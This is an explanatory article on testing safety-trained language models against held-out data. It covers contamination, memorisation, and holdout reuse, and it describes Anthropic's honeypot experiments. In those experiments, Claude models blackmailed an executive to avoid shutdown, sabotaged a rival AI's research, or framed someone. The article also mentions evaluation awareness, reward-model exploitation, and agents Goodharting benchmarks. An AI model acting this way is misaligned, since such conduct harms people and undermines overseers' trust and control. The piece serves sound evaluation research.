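# Testing Aligned Models on Their Own Safety Training Data, and How to Build Held-Out Tests

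## What a safety corpus is and how a test becomes circular

A safety corpus is a collection of prompts, dialogues or documents that a developer uses to train a language model to behave safely. Developers sometimes test the model's safety with prompts that come from the same corpus or closely resemble prompts in it. In the simplest case, a developer collects 1,000 harmful requests, writes a refusal for each and trains a model on the pairs. The developer then tests the model on the same 1,000 requests and reports that it refuses 99% of them.

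That figure is useful because it shows that the model now does what the developer taught it, on the prompts used to teach it. If it were 60%, something would be wrong with the data or the training code. But the figure does not show whether the model would refuse a new harmful request, whether it would refuse one of the original thousand in another language or forty messages into a conversation, or whether it has started to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. It also does not show how much the training changed the model, since the model may have refused 950 of the requests beforehand.

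An experiment with nearly the same numbers avoids the crudest version of the mistake. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on stopping models from refusing harmless requests, uses about 1,000 toxic prompts for safety training and then tests on 938 toxic prompts from five existing benchmarks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls such tests "refusal benchmarks", meaning sets of harmful questions to which the only safe response is a refusal. Testing on different prompts is better than reusing the training prompts, but how much better depends on where both sets came from.

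### Where safety data enters training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

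Post-training data are tiny compared with pretraining data. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) lists 6 terabytes of pretraining text, about 3 gigabytes of fine-tuning examples, 0.8 gigabytes of preference pairs and 0.5 gigabytes of reinforcement-learning prompts. A single safety dataset can be a small fraction of the fine-tuning data. CoCoNot, for example, supplies 10,957 of some 2.1 million fine-tuning examples in the breakdown that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces.

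Safety corpora take several forms. Refusal examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and preference pairs set a safe answer beside an unsafe one. Some developers write down principles and train on documents that explain them. Others have a language model generate scenarios in which an assistant is tempted to misbehave but behaves well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried both. It used documents about the "constitution" that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and tens of thousands of generated scenarios in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Those scenarios resemble honeypots, which are tests that give a model a chance to misbehave while apparently unobserved.

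A safety corpus can also be used before post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained small models on harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts during the last part of pretraining.

### Training, validation and test data

The usual protection against circular testing is to divide the data into three parts before training starts. The developer uses the training data to train the model, the validation data to compare versions and choose one, and the test data only after making that choice. A held-out prompt set, in the strict sense, consists of test prompts that the developer keeps out of training and out of every decision made while developing the model.

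*ReSI* (2026), a safety-training method, follows this pattern with WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers trained on the dataset's training split, reserved 128 requests for validation and ran the final test on a separate split of 2,000 prompts. They call this final test "in-distribution", meaning that its items come from the same kind of source as the training data. They also tested on items from other sources, including 400 from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. A test is out-of-distribution when its items come from a different kind of source than the training data.

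A developer can test the trained model on its training items, a random portion of the corpus held out of training, or items from another source.

A model's scores on its training items can keep improving after its scores on held-out items have stopped. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents a training run in which the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text) dropped each time the data repeated, to 0.38 and then 0.34, while scores on held-out benchmarks flattened within the first pass. Part of the gain from repetition is memorisation, meaning that the model's behaviour on an item depends on that item having been in the training data. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, is designed to expose memorisation. For each task, it compares 250 items that a model trained on with 250 from the same distribution that it did not train on.

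A random split keeps a model from scoring well by memorising individual test items. Suppose the developer in the opening case sets aside 100 of the 1,000 requests, trains on the other 900 and tests on the 100. If the same few contractors wrote all the requests in one fortnight, from one list of topics, the 100 still share their phrasing, length, subjects and blind spots with the 900. A good score then supports a claim about how the model would handle more requests from those contractors.

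A classifier can score much higher on a random split of its training datasets than on data from a different source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers that separate malicious prompts from benign ones based on a language model's internal activations. On test splits from datasets that were also in training, the classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random benign one 99.7% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, so misrankings rose from about 3 to 88 per 1,000 pairs. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and several datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognising the source instead of the attack. The gap persisted on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. However,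 these classifiers are prompt filters, and an assistant that has learned to refuse may rely on such cues more or less than they do.

It also matters which training data a developer held the test items out of. In Anthropic's *auditing hidden objectives*, researchers deliberately gave a model a flaw for auditors to find. They trained it on documents describing 52 errors that reward models make (a reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning), then trained it further to exploit 47 of them. They tested it on the other five, which it had read about but not been trained to exploit, and on errors introduced only at test time, which were absent from both the documents and the exploitation training.

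### Five routes from training to test

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. It covers the most visible ways a test can overlap with training, but other kinds of overlap involve no shared text. The table lists these overlaps from most to least visible.

| Route | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" | The identical sentence |
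| Near-duplicate | The same sentence | "I have no key to the flat next door. What's a way in?" |
| Same generator or template | "How do I open my neighbour's [door] without a key?" | "How do I open my neighbour's [car] without a key?" |
| Same rubric or judge | A grader rewards any answer that opens with an apology | The same grader marks answers about tax fraud |
| Repeated adjustment | The developer tries twenty mixtures of training data | The developer releases whichever mixture scores best |

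Identical items get into tests mostly because datasets borrow from each other. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones. Lu and colleagues checked three refusal tests for overlap with the sources of their own safety text. AdvBench shared 2 of 520 prompts and the unsafe half of XSTest shared 3 of 200, but BeaverTails, which was itself one of the sources, shared 196 of 1,000, including 185 exact matches. They removed the overlapping prompts before computing their main results, which is the right fix and is easy once the overlap has been found.

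Developers usually check training data for test items by searching for shared runs of words. For *Rufus-Air*, the developers sampled about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and dropped any training example that contained at least half of one item's phrases. They concede that such filters "cannot rule out all leakage". These searches can miss even exact matches. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of its developers' search tool failed on one reading-comprehension benchmark because of a preprocessing fault.

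This kind of search misses most near-duplicates, which are prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. *HARC* (2026) reports that one of its safety training sets overlaps with its attack benchmarks "in topic but not in exact prompt". This rules out identical prompts but doesn't show how many test prompts are reworded training requests.

Test items may be new in both wording and request but still come from the same template or generator as the training data. HolisticBias, a bias test that Röttger and colleagues describe, combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptors to make 459,800 test cases. A random split of those cases would put the same templates in both the training and test sets. Using language models to generate prompts raises a similar concern. Of the 102 datasets in the review that were published since 2023, 21 consist entirely of machine-written prompts,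 most commonly from a variant of GPT-3.5.

Training and test sets with different names can still share a source. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trains a detector of harmful prompts on WildGuardMix and tests it on WildJailbreak, but both datasets draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. To measure how much this overlap helped, the paper also reports results on a subset of test prompts that share little wording with the training set and use attack strategies missing from it. Scores on this subset were 2 to 3 points lower in F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The paper attributes the drop to a modest advantage from overlap, but the subset may also just be harder, and the drop alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. *Tulu 3* (2024) likewise tests on prompts from the WildGuard and WildJailbreak families, while noting that both are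 popular as training data.

A test with new prompts can still be circular if its grading is shared with training. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. If the same judge or written rubric supplies both the training reward and the test score, the model can learn to give answers that this particular judge or rubric scores highly. How much this could matter depends on how much judges differ. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges on the same outputs and found that they agreed almost perfectly on which harmless requests a model had wrongly refused (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance in borderline cases (0.356). Most of the disagreement came from answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A model trained to satisfy one of those judges on borderline answers could score much worse with the other, though the comparison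 did not involve training against either.

Repeated adjustment can make a test circular even if the test shares no prompt, template or judge with training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation can have an effect similar to training on it when the developer has many things to vary. The report calls this Goodharting, which means improving a measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure, and the developer may not notice doing it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post criticizing the company's handling of chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), argues that there are many ways to accidentally put training pressure on properties that were supposed to be held out. Detecting repeated adjustment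 would take a record of how often the developer looked at the test and what changed afterwards, because a search through the training data won't reveal it.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that training metrics can't reveal overlap between fine-tuning data and a benchmark, because the loss falls and the accuracy rises exactly as they would if the model had really improved. Detecting the overlap therefore requires an outside check, such as a withheld variant of the benchmark or a test set built after collection of the training data has ended. Detection is even harder for outsiders when the test data are undisclosed. Of the 16 model releases with safety results that Röttger and colleagues examined, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed test data.

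### Two uses for models that never saw the corpus

A model is exposed if it was trained on the safety corpus in question and unexposed if it was not, even if it has had other safety training.

One use of an unexposed model is as a baseline for the exposed model. If an unexposed model already refuses 95% of the thousand requests in the opening case, the developer's 99% is a small improvement. If it refuses 40%, the training changed a lot, at least on those requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench on successive versions of Olmo 3 and found unsafe answers 39.0% of the time before post-training and 3.9% of the time in the final Instruct version. The safe rate was therefore already 61.0% before post-training, compared with 96.1% at the end, though some of that 61.0% may come from a raw text predictor failing to give any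 usable answer. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it cannot isolate the contribution of any one corpus.

To measure the effect of safety text, Lu and colleagues trained one branch of a model on 500 million tokens of it and another on the same amount of ordinary web text. They then put both branches through identical post-training, which included some refusal examples. After supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often, 88.2% for the safety-text branch and 89.5% for the web-text branch. DPO on general preference data then cut refusals by 24.0 points in the safety-text branch and 32.2 points in the web-text branch. The safety text therefore gave about 8 points of protection, but without the web-text branch as a baseline, the 24-point drop would have looked like a failure.

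The other use of unexposed models is as test subjects. A corpus-derived prompt is a test prompt written from the safety corpus or its sources. Such prompts are suspect for the exposed model but new to an unexposed one, whose score therefore measures how it behaves. Establishing that they are new takes some care. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them, and note that pretraining for both models ended before Anthropic published the honeypot scenarios in the test. This rules out exposure during pretraining but not during later training, and they disclose in the same post that Haiku 4.5's production training included generated scenarios built to resemble the test. Even when a prompt is new, a model can recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

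An evaluation fleet is a group of exposed and unexposed models tested on the same prompt set. It gives both kinds of result together, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose four unexposed models refuse 70% of a set of corpus-derived prompts and the exposed model refuses 99%. The 70% is a finding about those four models and a reference point for the 99%. The 99% doesn't show whether the exposed model would refuse harmful requests from other sources. Testing that requires prompts that are new to the model.

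## Why a score on trained prompts cannot show generalisation

Learning theory distinguishes training error, the share of training examples a model gets wrong, from expected error, the probability that it gets a new case from the same source wrong. A developer can calculate the training error exactly but can only estimate the expected error.

If a model is fixed before anyone draws a random sample of cases, its error on the sample is a fair estimate of its expected error. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets as an exercise the proof that the two are equal when averaged over random samples. A model that wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests would get a perfect score on 100 randomly drawn requests only about once in 38,000 tries, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that a model wrongly answers fewer than 10% of such requests. In training, however,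 the developer collects the examples first and then adjusts the model until it does well on them, so the developer should expect a high score on those examples whether or not the model does well elsewhere.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work out how many examples it would take for a perfect training score to guarantee something anyway. Any one bad predictor is unlikely to look perfect by luck, but training searches through a huge number of predictors, and the more there are, the likelier it is that a bad one looks perfect. Suppose training chooses from a finite collection of |H| predictors, at least one of which makes no mistakes. Then

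m ≥ log(|H|/δ) / ε

randomly drawn examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any predictor with a perfect training score has an expected error of at most ε. One of the book's examples of a finite collection is every C++ program of up to a billion bits. For an expected error of at most 10%, the formula then requires nearly 7 billion examples, and the weights of even a small language model take up far more than a billion bits. A model trained on 1,000 safety prompts may still do well on new ones. Its perfect score just doesn't guarantee it.

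### The lookup table

A program could store the 1,000 harmful requests in the safety corpus, refuse any input that exactly matches one of them and answer everything else. It would refuse 100% of the trained prompts, but would comply if one letter of a request were changed. A model that has learned to recognise harmful requests would also refuse 100% of them. Because both are certain to get this score, it is no evidence for one over the other.

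Other kinds of behaviour produce the same score too:

| What the model learned | Trained prompts it refuses | New harmful prompts it refuses | Harmless prompts it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 exact requests | All | None | None |
| A few words that appear in every request | All | Those with the words | Those with the words |
| To refuse everything | All | All | All |
| To recognise harmful requests | All | All | None |

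New harmful prompts rule out the exact lookup table, but it takes harmless prompts as well to rule out a model that refuses everything.

Nobody would build a safety system as a lookup table, but flexible models can behave like one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the labels on a collection of images with random ones and trained ordinary neural networks on the result. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, with the training settings unchanged. No rule connected the images to the labels, so the networks could only have memorised them.

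The same networks also do well on new images when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports that training error is low with both real and random labels, but expected error is low only with real ones. Test accuracy on real data stays very good even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation. So a developer who trains a model on sensible refusals has some reason to expect that it will refuse new harmful requests. But that reason comes from experience with other networks, and the developer had it before running the test. How much a model generalises also varies a lot. According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), deep learning typically reaches 95–100% accuracy on training data even where test accuracy is only 50–80%.

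### Memorisation as a difference between models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorisation by comparing models that saw an item with models that didn't. They adapted the definition from earlier work on classifiers:

memorisation of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

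For a safety prompt, the measure of performance could be the refusal rate. Suppose models trained on a request for help picking a lock refuse it 99% of the time. If otherwise similar models that never saw the request refuse it 97% of the time, memorisation accounts for 2 points. If they refuse it 30% of the time, memorisation accounts for 69 points. The trained models score 99% in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires testing models that never saw the request.

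To estimate both terms, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections. Each model saw a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. In the news collection, an article written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, where 1 would mean that only the models trained on it could predict it. Formulaic articles about stock options scored about 0.04 because models could predict them from similar articles. The hardest documents also scored low because even the models trained on them never learned them. The models were trained on the same data 60 times over, much more than is usual for large models, so the amounts of memorisation may not carry over to larger models.

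Few developers could train 400 versions of a large model. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on models memorising private data, shows that comparing just two models gives an estimate that is correct on average, provided a random split determines which data each is trained on and the training is otherwise the same. Whatever the models would learn about the item from the rest of the data cancels out. The estimate is noisy, though, because it depends on one random split and two training runs. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes another way to use fewer models, which is to train a few that each leave out an entire subset of the data.

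Leaving out a whole subset is also better when a safety corpus is repetitive. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that an item's measured effect on itself was three times lower on average when the training data contained near-duplicates of it. Suppose a corpus contains forty versions of the lock-picking request. Removing one changes almost nothing, because the other 39 teach the same refusal. A developer who removed each version in turn would find almost no memorisation, even if the model would comply had it been trained on none of them. The comparison model should therefore be trained without any of the corpus.

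Researchers also use "memorisation" to mean reproducing training text word for word, which can give different results from the counterfactual measure. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that when models were given no prompt, or just one common word, most of the training text they reproduced was duplicated licences, code and templates. Text with that many copies tends to score low on the counterfactual measure. Word-for-word matching isn't much use for testing refusals, because a stock refusal matches the training data whether or not the request was in it.

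### The four-cell comparison

If the exposed model refuses more corpus-derived prompts than the unexposed one, the difference could come from general learning, from something specific to the corpus, or from both. To separate them, a developer can also test both models on independent prompts, which call for the same behaviour but come from unrelated sources. These figures are invented:

| | Corpus-derived prompts | Independent prompts |
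|---|---|---|
| Exposed model refuses | 99% | 80% |
| Unexposed model refuses | 70% | 65% |
| Gain | 29 points | 15 points |

The part of the gain tied to the corpus is the gain on corpus-derived prompts minus the gain on independent prompts:

(99 − 70) − (80 − 65) = 14 points

The 15-point gain on independent prompts estimates how much the training helped outside the training corpus. The extra 14 points on the trained prompts include both memorisation and anything the model learned about the corpus's phrasing and topics. Holding a random portion of the corpus out of training would help to separate the two. The unexposed model's scores of 70% and 65% serve only as baselines.

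Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a single model over time. It takes the change in the model's performance on a batch of text after training on it and subtracts the change on text the model never trained on. Simply comparing performance on trained and untrained text is valid only if the training text was chosen at random. It wasn't if, for example, the developer removed duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. Difference-in-differences requires only that performance on both sets would have changed by the same amount without training on the batch, and that this training had no effect before it happened.

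The four-cell comparison likewise assumes that the exposed model's advantage would be the same on both prompt sets if nothing were tied to the corpus. This is most plausible when the sets are equally hard. A difference in difficulty cancels out only if it affects both models equally. Unequal effects are a serious risk when the unexposed model comes from another developer. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed to published tests, so a comparison between models can mix the effects of capability and exposure.

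Rewriting prompts can also change their difficulty. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites results in which models known to be uncontaminated scored about 21 points higher on the original wording of one benchmark than on paraphrases. Its method measures the effect of rewording on a private set of questions that no model could have seen, then subtracts it. Because the effect may differ between the private set and the benchmark, the method widens the final range to allow for the difference and shows the results for several allowances chosen in advance. A developer could do the same for corpus-derived and independent prompts.

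The two sets also need equal room to improve. Suppose the unexposed model already refuses 95% of corpus-derived prompts and the exposed model refuses 99%, while on independent prompts the rates are 60% and 80%. The formula gives 4 − 20 = −16 points, which suggests that the corpus helped less with its own prompts than with independent ones. But the gain on corpus-derived prompts could not have exceeded 5 points. The exposed model's odds of refusing are about 5.2 times the unexposed model's on the corpus-derived prompts and only 2.7 times on the independent ones, which reverses the conclusion. If the sign of the answer depends on the scale, the developer should report both scales or find harder prompts. Testing several unexposed models would help show how scores on the two sets are related. *ConStat* (2024), a method that detects contamination by comparing a model with many reference models,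 allows this relationship to be curved.

Hidden overlap can make the corpus-tied part look too small. If the independent prompts include reworded corpus prompts, subtracting the gain on them removes part of the effect the developer wanted to measure. To see how large this problem could be, Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on published arithmetic questions. Scores rose 25 points more on the leaked questions than on questions that had not been leaked, and 19 points more on paraphrases of the leaked questions that the models had never seen. A developer who used those paraphrases as the independent prompts would get an estimate of about 6 points instead of 25. These figures are uncertain, and the share of the effect that carried over to paraphrases could be anywhere from 50% to all of it. The estimate can also be too small if the supposedly unexposed model has seen the corpus-derived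 prompts, because its baseline is then too high.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids most of these problems by design. Singh wrote 2,048 multiple-choice programming tasks with arbitrary correct answers, so a model could know an answer only by having seen it. He then fine-tuned pairs of models from the same starting point, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one model had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrases. Singh trained each model only once, so these ranges don't include variation between training runs. Because the tasks had no rule to learn, the gain on paraphrases must have come from exposure. A model that refuses a paraphrased harmful request, however, may have memorised the original or learned the rule, and the paraphrase alone isn't enough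 to tell which.

### How a held-out set wears out

Even if a prompt set is kept out of training, its scores become biased once developers use them to make decisions. Suppose a developer tries twenty mixtures of training data, and every resulting model would refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run. On a test of 100 prompts, the best of the twenty will score about 95% by luck, if their errors are unrelated. The developer then releases that model and reports a refusal rate of 95%, about five percentage points too high.

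This is easy to correct for if the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance. It is harder under adaptive reuse, where each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by chance, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training and held-out data, but only 50% accurate on fresh data. The analyst had used the held-out records only to check which attributes to keep, but this still inflated the classifier's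 accuracy on them.

Dwork and colleagues' solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the training score with the held-out score. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, and the scores it reported were off by up to about 4 points.

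Another of their methods gives only pass-or-fail answers and limits the number of failures. Twenty such answers can form about a million different sequences, but only 211 if at most two are failures. With fewer possible sequences, the analyst can learn less about the held-out data, so the next decision can depend less on its quirks. A safety team could apply this idea without the mathematics by telling the people who design the training only whether a model passed, and by replacing the prompts after a set number of failures.

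These guarantees apply only to new cases from the same source as the held-out set. The amount of overfitting from reusing a held-out set varies in practice. Machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit models for scoring on the same public test, have shown little sign of substantial overfitting.

Anthropic describes a way to limit how much its audits and monitoring lose their value as held-out tests when it fixes problems in its models. When an audit or monitoring finds a problem, its researchers write a simple test that recreates it and try out fixes against that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source, and nobody trains or iterates against the audits or monitoring while developing the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that their findings still influence training indirectly. Some loss of value is unavoidable, because a test is useful only if its results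 can affect decisions.

### When testing on trained prompts is reasonable

Testing a model on its trained prompts is useful for finding faults in training. A model that fails has neither memorised the answers nor learned the rule, since either would let it pass. The data may contain contradictory examples, a later stage of training may have undone what the model learned earlier, or the training code may be broken. The test is also easy to run, since the prompts already exist. But a pass only rules out those faults, and raising the score from 97% to 99% doesn't make it better evidence about new prompts.

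Trained prompts are also useful for regression tests, which check whether a later change has broken something that used to work. Refusals can weaken during training that has nothing to do with safety, as they did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. A developer who runs the old safety prompts after every update has a good chance of noticing this. But the test can miss a model that still refuses the familiar prompts and has become worse at refusing new ones. It also stops being useful if the developer retrains on the prompts the model fails, because the score then recovers whether or not the underlying problem is fixed.

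Testing on the training distribution makes the most sense when a behaviour is narrow and its cases in deployment match those in training. For example, a pharmacy chatbot might accept only 200 fixed questions from a menu and have to send 30 of them to a pharmacist. A developer can test all 200, and even a lookup table would be safe. If customers type their own questions instead, the developer can randomly hold back some logged questions for testing and train on the rest. The result is a fair estimate for future questions, as long as they come from the same kind of customers. Similarly, Anthropic considers it "entirely reasonable" to add training data from the relevant distribution for simple problems, such as a model refusing too much or too little, but for blackmail by models acting as agents, it used training data very different from the test.

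This defence works only while deployment resembles training. The pharmacy may open the chatbot to customers in another country, or connect it to a system that can place orders. Someone trying to misuse it will look for questions that the training missed, and a random sample of past questions can't show how often that person will succeed.

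## Experiments that train on test-like safety data

Researchers can check whether training on test-like data improves behaviour elsewhere by training a model on such data, then giving it both the familiar test and an unfamiliar one. Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in honeypots. In one honeypot, a model that handles a company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues combined this test with two others, in which a model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

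### Training on honeypots

The researchers first trained on generated scenarios like those in the test. In some, the assistant could sabotage a rival AI system's work. A judge model removed transcripts in which the assistant took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), cut misbehaviour only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that scored Claude's answers during reinforcement learning worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

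Changing how the assistant explained itself helped much more. When generating the new answers, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing guidance a model receives before a conversation). The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, so the trained model saw only the answers. The assistant refused to misbehave in both the old and new answers, but it explained why more often in the new ones. In one old answer, it discusses its concerns about a rival system's safety record at length, then says it won't sabotage that system. In a new one, it considers its obligations, notes that changing the performance data would be falsification and looks for a proper way to object.

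| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on 85 million tokens of this data nearly solved the problem, as measured by the honeypots. But training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a held-out audit that covers a wider range of failures. The models tested on an older version of the audit included one trained on the 85-million-token set, so adding the reasoning and more data had not fixed this. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Anthropic used honeypot data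 in only two released models.

### Training on ethical advice

The last row of the table covers a set of conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces the ethical dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests faster ways to get approval. The assistant has no tools and nothing to gain, so the conversation looks very different from the blackmail test. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the models tested with the older version of the audit.

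The researchers' ablations, in which they removed one step of the data generation at a time, indicate that the quality of the answers accounted for most of the advice data's improvement. To make the data, Claude drafted a dilemma and revised it, answered it with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the revision of the dilemma, misbehaviour in the honeypots was 2%, within the margin of error of the full version. Without the rewriting of the answer, it was 19%, hardly better than no extra training. The advice was equally unlike the test in both cases, so its lack of resemblance to the test can't explain the difference.

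This also makes the audit result harder to interpret. The advice data differed from the honeypot data both in who faced the dilemma and in how carefully Claude had rewritten the answers. Training on honeypots whose answers had gone through the same rewriting would help separate the effects of these two differences. The advice data was also not fully independent of the honeypots, because it was generated starting from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets while tracking honeypot scores, which makes those scores closer to validation results than test results. The audit is better evidence, although it also covers a finite set of failures.

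Other data that looked nothing like the honeypots also helped. In separate experiments, the researchers trained a base model (one that had only been pretrained) on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Among the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less, which suggests that they had not just learned to recite it. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

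Kutasov and colleagues think the documents and stories worked because a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AI systems behave in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4's earlier safety training was mostly ordinary chats. In the research-sabotage honeypot, the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Some of its safe behaviour apparently depended on that name, and a test that always used the name could not have shown this.

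In another experiment, the researchers took reinforcement-learning tasks based on harmful chat requests, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the requests. They left the user's messages unchanged. Honeypot scores improved slightly but significantly faster when training included these tasks. So a little variety in the setting can help even if the requests stay the same.

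The experiments mostly used Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models, and the researchers warn that other developers may get different results with other base models and training systems. They do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encouraged that.

### Optimising for a benchmark without seeing it

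A developer can also overfit to a test by trying many training methods and keeping whichever scores best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated this search with AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and received its score.

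The agents optimised three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the benchmarks' names and what each measured, but never saw the test items. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.80 would have closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by improving only on the easiest benchmarks.

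Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. Each hidden benchmark tested the same underlying problem in a different scenario, subject area or format. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the optimised benchmarks also improved on the untrained model's score on the hidden one. The improvement held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

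Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

#### What happened with only one benchmark

One team of agents optimised only for Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same failure. On a third, the figure was −11.9%, meaning the model got worse.

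Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. They then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used. On average, scores changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

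The agents never had the test items, so memorisation can't explain this result. They had only scores, but with enough attempts they Goodharted one benchmark by finding methods that suited it and did little for the others.

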